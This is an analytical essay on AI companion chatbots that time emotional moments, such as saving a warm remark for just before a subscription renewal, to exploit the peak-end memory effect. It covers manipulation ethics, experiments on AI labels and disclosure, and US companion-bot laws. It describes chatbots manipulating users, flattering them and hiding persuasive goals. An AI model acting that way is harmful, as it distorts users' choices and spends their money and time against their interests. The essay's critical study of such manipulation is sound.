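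People often prefer whatever is already in place, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Pilli and Nallur expected mental effort to strengthen this preference. A harder task moved the results in that direction in all three scenarios, but the bias was statistically significant in only one. With about 42 people in each version of each scenario, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

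The experiment supports the limited point that what comes before a choice in a conversation may matter even when its subject is unrelated to the choice. But the researchers varied how hard people had to think, and they chose task subjects to avoid influencing the decision in other ways. A shopping agent that puts good news before an approval button would be relying on emotion, which this experiment didn't vary.

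Pilli and Nallur also describe an experiment by Yamamoto in which a chatbot left its answers slightly unfinished. Users asked more follow-up questions and spent longer on their decisions. The mechanism resembles "one more thing", although here it may have helped people think.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomised the order of emotional moments in a live AI conversation and then measured a later choice. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with two virtual robots, in which people watched a video instead of talking to a chatbot.

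A direct test would need versions of a conversation with the same average feeling but different peaks and endings. For example:

| Version | Intended feelings | Average | Peak-end formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak in the middle | 4, 8, 4, 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Peak at the end | 4, 4, 4, 8 | 5 | 8 |

The second and third versions would use the same content in different orders, so comparing them would isolate the effect of a strong ending. The even version would need different content, but it would help show whether a peak matters when it isn't at the end. If memory followed the average, people would remember all three equally well.

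The hard part is making a warm remark that works at any point in the conversation. Researchers could ask participants beforehand about something they were proud of, so that the chatbot could mention it early or late. All versions should last the same amount of time and end with the same brief goodbye. Otherwise, extra time or a more affectionate farewell might explain a difference in later behaviour.

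A separate group would rate their feelings after every message, to check whether moving a remark changes how it feels at the time. The main group shouldn't do this, because giving ratings during the experience weakened the effect of order in Ariely and Zauberman's experiments. If possible, some of the main group should skip the questions about how they remember the conversation, in case answering them affects the later choice.

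The cold-water experiment is a good model for measuring that choice. Each participant could talk to two companions with different names on two evenings, one with the emotional peak in the middle of the conversation and the other with the peak at the end. Researchers would vary which companion and which order came first. Some participants would choose one of the two for another conversation a day later. Others wouldn't choose until a month later, to show whether the effect lasts long enough to influence a subscription renewal.

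This design needs fairly few people because everyone experiences both versions. If 60% of people would choose the companion with the better ending, researchers would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If only 55% would choose it, researchers would need about 780.

Measuring ordinary return visits would take more people. If each user gets one version, and a better ending raises the share who come back from 50% to 55%, detecting the difference would take about 1,560 users per version, more than twice as many as in the whole colonoscopy trial. A study that size would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with millions of users. A company that already tests prompts on its users, like Slingshot AI, would just need prompts that differ only in when the emotional moments come.

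Researchers could test agents in a similar way. An agent would complete the same errands for every participant and report the same good and bad news in random order. A few days later, it would ask for permission to spend more money without checking first. Researchers should also test whether participants noticed and remembered the bad news. If participants granted more permission when the bad news came in the middle, it would be very important to know whether they had forgiven it or missed it.

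## When arranging an ending counts as manipulation

Suppose that experiment showed that a well-timed ending does bring users back. A company that used such endings could still deny manipulating anyone, because every conversation has to end with something. People in other fields also plan endings deliberately, and few people object. Teachers often finish a hard lesson with a problem the class can solve, doctors try not to close an appointment on the worst news, and novelists may rewrite a last chapter many times.

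Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, accepts a similar defence of default rules, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Some default has to apply, so he doesn't think choosing one is manipulative as long as officials don't hide or suppress anything.

The defence shows that arranging an ending isn't wrong in itself, but it doesn't show that every order is equally fair. If the woman rates her four messages 8, 5, 4 and 3, her average is 5 and the peak is 8 in any order. The peak-end formula gives 5.5 if the conversation ends on the 3, 6 if it ends on the 4, 6.5 if it ends on the 5, and 8 if it ends on the 8. Every order makes the evening look better than it was, but ending on the 8 exaggerates far more than the others. A company that chooses that order can't justify it just by saying that it had to choose some order.

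In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to his critics, Sunstein recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. An ending could be manipulative but justified, or free of manipulation but still bad for the user.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Suppose a company finds in tests that more users return the next day when its companion saves its warmest remark for last. It then adds an instruction to do this to the system prompt. The woman's companion now follows Thursday's order every evening, and she returns more often without knowing why.

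*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The companion fits this definition well, because the company exploits the way memory favours endings to affect whether the user returns, and she is unlikely to notice. Susser and colleagues consider damage to people's autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss, so they would have reason to object even if the app were free.

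Sunstein considers an attempt to influence a choice manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative by this definition, unlike a sign warning of deer, but he chose the word "sufficiently" to leave room for argument about the cases in between. The companion seems closer to subliminal advertising, because the order of the messages gives the woman nothing to think about. Even if the company pointed out that she has all month to think about renewing, that time would only partly help, because she would be reflecting on memories that the ordering had already improved.

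In Sunstein's account, lifting somebody's mood, for instance by taking them to lunch, is manipulation only if the aim is to influence a choice. The relationship also matters. People tolerate a lot of mood-setting in advertisements because everyone knows that advertisers want to sell things. But someone who studied psychology to steer her friends would be using them as instruments, which Sunstein considers inconsistent with friendship. A companion app is hard to classify on this view because the company has an advertiser's motives but its chatbot talks like a friend.

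Barnhill (2016) questions whether reflection is the right standard. Some judgements are rightly automatic, such as an immediate attraction to a food or a person, and Sunstein acknowledges that his definition may not cover attempts to change them. Judging whether an evening was enjoyable seems to be automatic in the same way. If a company distorts that judgement, the main problem may not be that the woman failed to deliberate.

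Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, looks at the influencer's attitude instead. On his account, somebody acts manipulatively if they:

- aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons she may have for doing so.

Klenk calls this careless influence. A meditation app might send reminders because they help users see why a break would do them good, or because they increase engagement whether or not users see a reason to take one. He counts the reminders as manipulative only if the company chose them for engagement.

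The companion's ending is careless in this sense. The company put the warm remark last because that brought users back, and would have ended on the dentist reminder if that had brought back more. Another company might end each chat by asking the user what had helped, so that she could see whether she had a reason to return. If the company kept asking even when return visits fell, its ending wouldn't be manipulative by Klenk's definition.

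All three accounts therefore treat the original companion as manipulative, but they come apart when the case changes:

| Change to the case | Susser and colleagues | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody planned the ordering, but the company keeps it because users return | Probably not manipulation | Probably not | Manipulation |
| The user knows about the ordering, but it still works | Not manipulation | Possibly | Manipulation |
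| The chatbot openly begs her to stay | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

For AI systems, the most important case is an ending that nobody planned. Sunstein insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, and "targeting and exploiting" a weakness also suggests intent. Klenk's account still applies, because a company that keeps whichever version brings more people back is aiming for return visits without checking whether that version gives users a reason to return. Klenk's account is therefore the most useful of the three for behaviour that emerges from training or testing.

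Klenk also objects to treating secrecy as essential to manipulation, because an act would then stop counting as manipulation as soon as the victim noticed it. He worries that governments would respond by educating the public instead of restraining manipulators. A user who has read about the peak-end effect might still remember Thursday too fondly, and it would be odd if her reading excused the company. Experiments would have to show how much knowing about the effect helps.

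Open pleading also shows that manipulation doesn't have to be secret. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He demonstrates it by telling the interviewer how sad he will be if people don't like his book, adding that he has two children and two dogs. A companion that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" does much the same thing without hiding anything.

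The drawback of Klenk's account is that it also covers many ordinary sales and much of what parents do with small children. He accepts this and doesn't treat manipulation as always wrong, so calling an ending manipulative in his sense is a reason to examine it but doesn't by itself show that it is wrong.

### Adding pain for the patient's own good

Armitage works through the ethics of arranging an ending in medicine, as doctors did when they added milder minutes to a colonoscopy.

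He thinks the practice has benefits. If it brings more patients back, repeat screening can catch disease earlier, when treatment usually costs less. The few extra minutes use few resources, and the groups that now attend least could gain most. The practice therefore appears to satisfy two standard principles of medical ethics, beneficence (acting for the patient's benefit) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly).

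Adding pain without telling the patient is harder to justify on grounds of autonomy. Doctors don't have to explain everything, and they routinely tell patients not to eat before surgery without saying why. Armitage argues that the duty to explain should depend on how significant the patient is likely to find the decision. Most patients would care about extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit. A doctor who adds it without telling them prevents them from making an informed decision and puts the doctor's judgement in place of theirs.

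The extra pain is also a harm that needs justifying. Doctors may cause a small harm to prevent a larger one, but here the patient hasn't agreed and may never get the benefit. Armitage asks whether the doctrine of double effect, a traditional rule about acts with both good and bad effects, could excuse the doctor. It has four conditions:

1. The act isn't wrong in itself. Prolonging the procedure probably passes.
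2. The doctor doesn't intend the harm as a goal or as a means. This fails, because the doctor uses the extra, milder pain to improve the memory.
3. The good effect can't happen without the harm. This also fails, since many patients return anyway and doctors have other ways to encourage them.
4. The harm isn't out of proportion to the good. This is unclear, because doctors would have to weigh the two for each patient, which means talking to the patient about it.

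A pleasant chat adds no pain, so the objection about harm is much weaker here. But the argument from benefit is weaker too. Doctors recommend a repeat colonoscopy for reasons unrelated to how the patient remembers the last one. When the woman returns to her AI companion, she may get good company, or she may lose an evening that she would have enjoyed more with her friend. The argument from benefit is stronger for a mental-health chatbot, though its developers would need evidence that returning is good for users.

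The doctrine of double effect doesn't excuse the company if the ending leads a user to pay for something she otherwise wouldn't want. The company profits because she remembers the chats as better than they were, so her mistaken memory is a means to that profit, not a side effect. The company could also have kept her as a customer by improving the chats.

Armitage's point about significance applies best here. The woman probably wouldn't care that her chatbot tries to say goodbye nicely, but she probably would if it saved its warmest remark for the minute before a payment screen.

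He also argues that prolonging the procedure isn't even a nudge, because a nudge leaves people free to choose and these patients don't know that they could refuse the extra minutes. He is right about the extra minutes, but the patients can still decide whether to come back, so the practice may be a nudge towards that later choice. Similarly, the woman can cancel her subscription whenever she likes, but she can't turn down an ordering she doesn't know about, so her freedom to cancel doesn't mean she has accepted the company's method.

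### Better evenings or better memories

Even without any added pain, saving a kind remark for last can make an evening worse, because the user has to do without it until then. Suppose the remark rates an 8 wherever it comes, and the other three messages rate a 4 before she hears it and a 5 afterwards:

| Position of the remark | Ratings | Total | Peak-end formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 5, 5, 5 | 23 | 6.5 |
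| Last | 4, 4, 4, 8 | 20 | 8 |

If the remark comes last, her evening is worse but she remembers it as better. A well-meaning designer would have to decide whether to prioritize her experience during the conversation or her memory of it.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences that almost completely ignore duration deserve respect. By their formula, a mixed experience is good overall only if the pleasure's intensity times its duration exceeds the displeasure's. For example, a user might spend an hour with a companion, mildly bored for the first 50 minutes, at −1, and delighted for the last 10, at +4. The pleasure is four times as intense, but the boredom lasts five times as long, so the total is 40 − 50 = −10. Because +4 is both the peak and the end, the user will probably still remember the hour as good. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this kind of duration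 neglect helps explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

The memory may matter too, because people enjoy remembering. The paper's example of an extended experience is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. If the woman thinks fondly of Thursday over breakfast, that pleasure also counts toward the total and might make up the missing three points. She might also care more about having a good story to tell, or about feeling close to someone, than about how many pleasant minutes she had. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by applying their standard only where a separate value judgement makes moment-by-moment experience relevant, and they don't claim that it covers everything people want.

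They dispute the argument that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them, but they don't conclude that somebody else should choose for her. They think there are sounder reasons to leave people alone, such as the value of freedom and the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it.

This is a problem for Sunstein's welfare objection to manipulation, which relies on people usually knowing their own interests best. If the woman's memory misleads her even when nobody interferes, the company could claim to know better. But it has little standing to settle conflicts between her experience and her memory, because it earns more by favouring the memory she relies on when deciding whether to pay for another month.

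### Could the company defend it openly?

Hang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with two robots and 1,000 yen, chose their design from a classification of 23 ways to nudge. It places nudges on two scales, based on whether they engage automatic or reflective thinking and how transparent they are. It lists the peak-end effect as "biasing the memory" of past experiences.

Emotional sequencing by a companion is an automatic, non-transparent nudge. Telling the woman about it would make it more transparent, but it could still affect her memory automatically.

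Hang and colleagues left out nudges that were hard to classify or that might raise ethical problems, but kept the peak-end effect. This is a weak endorsement, since they also kept deceptive visualisations. Besides, they wanted to make people more generous, while a company could use the same technique to sell subscriptions, and a classification of techniques can't distinguish between those purposes.

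The publicity test pays more attention to purpose. It tells people to use only influence that they would be willing to defend openly to those affected. Thaler and Sunstein adapted it from the philosopher John Rawls in their 2008 book on nudges, mainly with governments in mind. For a companion, the company would have to imagine explaining its ending to users:

- "Our chatbot says something kind before you go, because an abrupt goodbye is unpleasant."
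- "Our chatbot holds back its kindest remark until just before we ask for money, because you will then think more highly of the past month."

Most companies would happily publish the first explanation, but very few would publish the second. The test only works if the explanation is this specific, because almost anyone would defend "we design delightful conversations", which is vague enough to cover both.

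The test doesn't require the company to explain its endings during each chat, so an ending such as a kind goodbye can pass even if announcing it at the time would spoil it. Passing therefore doesn't mean the user has agreed to the ending. A company that has never examined its endings can't honestly claim to pass, because it doesn't know what it would be defending.

Sunstein considers transparency necessary in ordinary cases but not sufficient. He thinks people could fairly object to subliminal advertisements in a cinema chain's previews even if the chain announced them. A shameless company might be willing to defend almost anything, so the quality of the defence matters as well as the willingness to give it.

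### From a kind goodbye to a renewal offer

Sunstein judges influence by how far it bypasses reflection and by whether the person using it is well-meaning and informed. He accepts mild manipulation on welfare grounds when that person is both, but not when they are malign or don't know enough about those affected. The same warm ending can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on who arranges it and why.

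A kind goodbye is the least worrying case. If the companion wishes the woman luck at the dentist and lets her go, it makes the end of her evening slightly nicer and asks nothing of her. Like Sunstein's lunch, the goodbye isn't aimed at a choice. If the company notices that kind goodbyes also increase return visits, that needn't be a reason to remove them. It would be more worrying if the company kept only the goodbyes that brought people back.

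Closing a therapy session on progress needs more care, because the therapist does want to influence how the client sees the session and perhaps whether she returns. Suppose the client has made a phone call she had been avoiding for months. Ending on that call reminds her of something real and gives her a reason to continue, which is what Klenk asks for. The therapist could also explain the practice to her without embarrassment. But if the client has also stopped sleeping, a cheerful ending could leave her thinking that the treatment is working when she should be asking whether to change it. The therapist can still end on the phone call if they have properly discussed her sleep first. An AI therapist should meet the same standard, and its developers have an extra reason for caution if they choose between versions by counting return visits.

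The most worrying case is a high point timed just before a renewal offer. The company might steer the conversation towards an emotional moment when the offer is due, or wait for such a moment and show the offer then. Either way, the woman has just had a moment that rates an 8 when she decides whether to renew after a month that averaged 5. Sunstein thinks the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the influence succeeds in bypassing deliberation, and both are likely here. The woman also hears the warm remark from something that has been talking to her like a friend.

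The company could answer that it makes the offer when users can best appreciate what they are paying for. It could test this by showing the offer on a fixed date to a random group of users, whatever the mood of their last chat. If a smaller share of this group renewed than of other users, the usual timing had probably been persuading some people to pay for a month they would otherwise have declined.

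## What changes when users are told

A company that times its endings could answer the charge of manipulation by telling users about it. How much this helps depends on what it tells them, and there are at least four possibilities:

| What the user learns | Example of a notice |
|---|---|
| This is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI." |
| The company optimises conversations, and for what | "We keep whichever version of this chatbot brings the most users back the next day." |
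| The chatbot times its emotional moments | "Our chatbot saves its warmest remark for last, which can make a chat seem better in memory than it was." |
| The chatbot timed this moment | "I kept that remark until now so that you would want to come back." |

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) separated general notice from notice in the moment to explain why people accept some kinds of influence and reject others. A government could announce that school cafeterias put healthy food first in the line, or that it splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes. Both announcements give general notice, but the pictures would still make most people nervous. Bovens's explanation is that diners can see for themselves how the cafeteria has arranged the food that day, but viewers can't see the subliminal pictures.

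The last example in the table is a notice given in the moment. The two before it are general notices, although the one about optimisation gives the company's goal without its method. The AI label is neither, because it doesn't disclose any influence.

Bovens doesn't insist on a sign beside the food. He thinks these techniques "work best in the dark", so a sign could weaken them, and he asks only that a watchful person could work out what is going on. It is doubtful that emotional sequencing meets even this standard. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, list three kinds of fact that a person might know about a nudge, and a companion's user is in a different position with each:

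- **How things are arranged.** She can easily see that the warm remark came last.
- **What the arrangement does.** She could learn from a psychology book that endings affect memory.
- **Who arranged it, and why.** She can only guess, because a friend might also end an evening with a kind remark.

After thirty evenings with an AI companion, a user might suspect a pattern in how the conversations end, though she could never detect subliminal pictures on television, however much she watched. But if the company saves its best endings for the night of the renewal offer, she sees only one example a month, which makes the pattern harder to notice.

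### The AI label

Most users of companion apps would learn nothing from an AI label. In Karpas's podcast, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. A commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) makes a similar point about companions. De Freitas is more concerned about tactics that people don't recognise as manipulation, which an AI label doesn't reveal.

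Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults. Each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to win them over with facts without revealing this goal. Support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. Afterwards, 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, said they had talked to an AI.

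Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it, so the label told most readers something new. Even so, the messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, and the shift differed by only 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label.

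The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers may find convincing whoever the author is. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label would weaken a message more if it sounded personal and human. That would matter for a companion, whose warmest remarks are personal. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect.

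However, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) found no such weakening in live conversations. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure, including how understood and cared for people felt. Perhaps these participants, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, already knew they were talking to an AI.

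Earlier findings are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, disclosing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but didn't change whether people intended to use its advice. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure, since people can rate a message lower and still be influenced by it.

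### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. People in this group also argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale.

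This experiment is the best evidence so far that a notice can weaken a chatbot's influence. It can't show which part of the notice had the effect, and an order to conceal something would probably make people suspicious by itself. It also tested arguments, which users can dispute more easily than the way a conversation ends. A user who learns that a chatbot is meant to change her mind about a tax can look for holes in its case, but if she learns that it saves its warm remarks for last, she has no claim to dispute, because the remarks were true and she enjoyed hearing them.

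The flattering chatbot is a closer comparison for this reason. Some of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others also read that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how likely they said they were to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. (A small benefit remains possible, since the confidence intervals for being in the right extended to about 0.2 standard deviations.)

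The warnings also didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, while a warning affects only what people think of the chatbot. A warm ending presumably works through much the same feelings.

The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* came closer to testing disclosure during the persuasion itself. Participants chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. Another group used the same kind of chatbot, but the researchers warned them beforehand that it would promote some products and labelled each of these "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. The difference could easily be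 due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 percentage points.

A more specific notice doesn't always protect people better. The "Sponsored" labels identified exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, but they had much less effect than the quoted instructions did in the policy experiment. People may expect shops to promote things. They may also not have minded, since the researchers picked the sponsored books at random and there was no reason to think them worse than the rest.

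### What happens to nudges after disclosure

Research on ordinary nudges offers more evidence about disclosure, and it mostly contradicts Bovens's guess that nudges work best when people don't notice them. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Each publication compared the same sort of nudge with and without a notice.

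Disclosed nudges influenced behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). The researchers found no clear effect of disclosure on other outcomes, such as people's trust in whoever was nudging them or their sense that their freedom was threatened.

"At least as well" is a fairer summary than "better". Two statistical corrections for missing or unpublished results moved the estimate to −0.09 and −0.04, and both intervals included zero, while a third correction raised it to 0.40. The average effect in preregistered research, where the researchers had committed to their plans in advance, was only 0.04. Disclosure also brought no measurable gain in the studies that included a group with no nudge. Some of the notices directly asked participants to help the researchers, which can increase compliance but has little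 to do with transparency.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 117 effects, 103 come from studies of default settings. Only two come from field studies, both about food choices, and they average 0.02.

None of the 23 publications seems to have tested a nudge that works through people's memory of an experience. The closest to a test of ordering is a study by Zhuo and colleagues, with 1,219 participants in the UK, that used an online list of products sorted by carbon footprint. According to Michaelsen, telling people about the order did not change their choices. But shoppers can see a whole list at once and scroll past the top. The order affects which product they notice, and the researchers did not ask them later how they remembered the shopping.

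There is good reason to doubt that results for defaults carry over to endings. A default can look like a recommendation, and a notice may make that recommendation clearer, which could explain why disclosure doesn't weaken the default's effect. A notice also makes a default easier to undo, because the person knows which box to untick. A user who learns that a remark was timed for the end of a conversation gets no recommendation, and she can't go back and hear the remark earlier.

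Michaelsen's review raises several problems even for defaults:

- **Many people don't take the notice in.** In several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. The results therefore show what happens when researchers tell people about a nudge, which may differ from what happens when people are aware of it.
- **The notice can be a nudge itself.** In one study by Paunov and colleagues, a disclosure message changed behaviour by itself, apparently by more than the default did.
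- **Participants may want to please.** The most common task was to answer extra survey questions without pay, as a favour to the researchers. Many participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work and their payment.
- **Little was at stake.** People who give up a few minutes or a small bonus may not care enough to resist.

Disclosure does sometimes change what people do. In an experiment by Gråd and colleagues, a notice cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Michaelsen still concludes that if disclosure made people strongly reject nudges, the existing experiments would have detected it. That seems right for defaults, but it may not hold for AI companions. Their users have more at stake than 50 cents, and they aren't trying to help the company that wants them to return, as participants in an experiment might try to help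 a researcher.

### Respect without protection

Suppose 50% of users return the next day when the chatbot makes its warmest remark early, and 55% when it saves the remark for last. If 55% still return after the company tells them about the timing, the company has treated them with more respect but hasn't protected them from the effect. If the figure drops to 50%, the extra visits depended on secrecy, much as Armitage worries that the benefit of a longer colonoscopy would disappear once doctors explained it. Disclosure therefore seems either to leave the influence in place or to show that the company relied on users' ignorance.

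An effect that survives disclosure can be less worrying than it sounds, because it can survive when users are content with it. Bovens finds nudges less worrying when they move people towards what they want overall. A client who wants to finish a course of therapy with a chatbot, for example, may be glad of session endings that bring her back, and may even have chosen the chatbot for that reason.

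Not everything that depends on secrecy is wrong, either. A joke doesn't work if the comedian gives away the punchline first, but audiences don't feel manipulated because they know how jokes work and have agreed to wait. Similarly, a company could explain at sign-up that its chats end warmly and then not mention it every night. If that general notice were enough to remove the extra visits, the company would have a real problem, because users who understood the practice would have stopped accepting it.

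Disclosure could also remove only part of the effect, as it did in the policy experiment. Both objections then apply, because some of the influence depends on people not knowing the chatbot's purpose and the rest continues after they know.

It would be easy to misread such a result in a companion app. A notice can put people off the company whatever it does to the ordering, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign more harshly once they had read its instructions. Suppose a company tested both orders with and without a notice that its chatbot may time its warm remarks, and got these (invented) return rates:

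| | Warm remark early | Warm remark last |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 50% | 55% |
| Notice | 47% | 52% |

The notice lowered every return rate by three points, but the ordering still adds five. Only a test with all four groups can show this, because comparing just the 55% with the 52% would suggest that the notice had removed more than half of the ordering's effect.

For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting that a notice had halved a five-point effect on return visits, a company would need about 12,500 users in each of the four groups. The design in which everybody tries two companions and picks one would need fewer people. If a notice reduced the share choosing the better ending from 60% to 55%, researchers could detect the drop with about 1,530 people who saw the notice and the same number who didn't.

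### Whether informed users can refuse

A company might reply that it doesn't matter if the effect persists after disclosure, because a user who knows about the timing can still close the app or cancel her subscription.

De Marco and Douglas offer some support for this reply, and even argue that people can resist a nudge they don't know about. They imagine a company whose chief executive secretly has unhealthy snacks placed at eye level in the cafeteria. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, chooses something healthier. Liliana feels tempted, reminds herself of her diet and leaves the snacks alone. Both resist fairly easily, though neither knows that anyone arranged the food to influence them.

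A companion's user could do the same if she had a rule, such as chatting on only two evenings a week or cancelling in June whatever happens. But Jacob and Liliana can weigh the nudge against what they already know they want, while a user who hasn't decided whether to renew has mostly her memory to go on. Liliana can recognise a temptation and resist it, but a memory that Thursday was lovely doesn't feel like a temptation, so the user has no obvious reason to resist it.

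A notice would give her a reason to correct her memory of Thursday, but little guidance on how much to correct it. She would have to subtract three points to get from the peak-end formula's 8 to the average of 5, and no ordinary notice would contain that number. She might subtract nothing, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one reason their general warnings failed. She could also subtract too much and dismiss an evening that had helped her.

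The shopping experiment shows that the freedom to refuse can have little effect. People could choose a different book at no cost, yet most who had read the warning still took a sponsored one. The researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. In the groups where the chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, from somewhere between 30% and 39%. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels all along. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, possibly because they liked it.

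Some evidence supports the company's side. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, and the tactics that seemed most manipulative in De Freitas's farewell experiments also produced the strongest intentions to quit. But these are stated intentions, and a kind remark arouses less suspicion than those tactics.

### Why an ordering is hard to disclose

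A "Sponsored" label applies to a particular product, but an emotional ordering spans several messages. The woman received the same four messages on Tuesday and Thursday in a different order, and a label on the warm one would have been wrong on Tuesday, when it came first. The company would have to label the whole conversation, and it couldn't be sure the label was right until the conversation ended.

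The company may also not know what to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because somebody had written them. A companion that learned from user ratings how to end conversations has no such instructions. Its developers could honestly publish the goal they trained it for and not mention timing, because they hadn't noticed any pattern in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice about purpose depends on what the company reports, so it can mislead.

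Telling users in the moment is even harder. To claim truthfully that the chatbot held a remark back, the company would need to know that the chatbot could have made the remark earlier and would have done so under a different reward or prompt. The company could estimate this by replaying the conversation many times with another version of the model. But that would give only a probability, and a notice such as "there is a 60% chance that I saved this for last" would seem strange to the user.

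A notice after the last message also becomes the new last message. Suppose one appears after the woman's 8 on Thursday and she rates it 4. The peak-end formula then gives (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 instead of 8. A reminder to update the app would lower the score just as much if she also rated it 4, so the drop wouldn't show that the notice's content made a difference. An experiment on such notices would therefore need a comparison group that saw an equally dull message about something else.

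The company could also make the notice charming. The companion might fondly admit that it had been saving that remark all evening in the hope of seeing her tomorrow. If she rates this admission a 9, it becomes both the peak and the end, and the remembered value rises from 8 to 9. The disclosure would be accurate, but it would also strengthen the effect it disclosed. Michaelsen uses the term "double nudge" for a nudge combined with a disclosure that has its own influence.

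Moving the notice to the start of the chat avoids this problem, but she may have forgotten it by the end. If it appears every evening, she will probably stop reading it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect their own notice to become less effective with repetition. The renewal screen may be the best place, if the company doesn't show that screen right after a chat. She would see the notice there while relying on her memory of the month, and it wouldn't become part of any evening's ending. Apparently nobody has yet compared these placements in a companion app.

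## What the law requires to be disclosed and what it forbids

A growing number of laws require chatbots to carry notices, and some forbid particular kinds of emotional influence. We can test how far each law reaches by applying it to the same hypothetical companion.

Suppose a companion app costs $20 a month. On the evening a user's subscription is due for renewal, the system prompt tells the chatbot to save its warmest remark for the end of the chat, and the app shows the renewal screen straight afterwards. The remark is true, the price is clear, and the chatbot never claims to be human. The users include the woman from the earlier examples and a 16-year-old boy.

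### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with companion chatbot laws in September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve contain a duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the details vary:

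| State | Notice to adults | Notice to minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | The same |
| California | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | From July 2027, a notice repeated during long chats |
| Washington, from January 2027 | At the start, then every three hours | At the start, then every hour |

Under California's condition, an app that advertises itself as an "AI companion" could argue that no reasonable person would be misled, and show the woman no disclosure. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with California's law doesn't mean they comply with Washington's or Oregon's.

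California's notice requirements for minors may also lapse temporarily. The state's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires a company that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break every three hours. A second law, known as Adam's Law, deletes those duties, and its replacements start on July 1, 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, and this one sets no later date for the deletion. The boy could therefore go without either set of notices for the first half of 2027.

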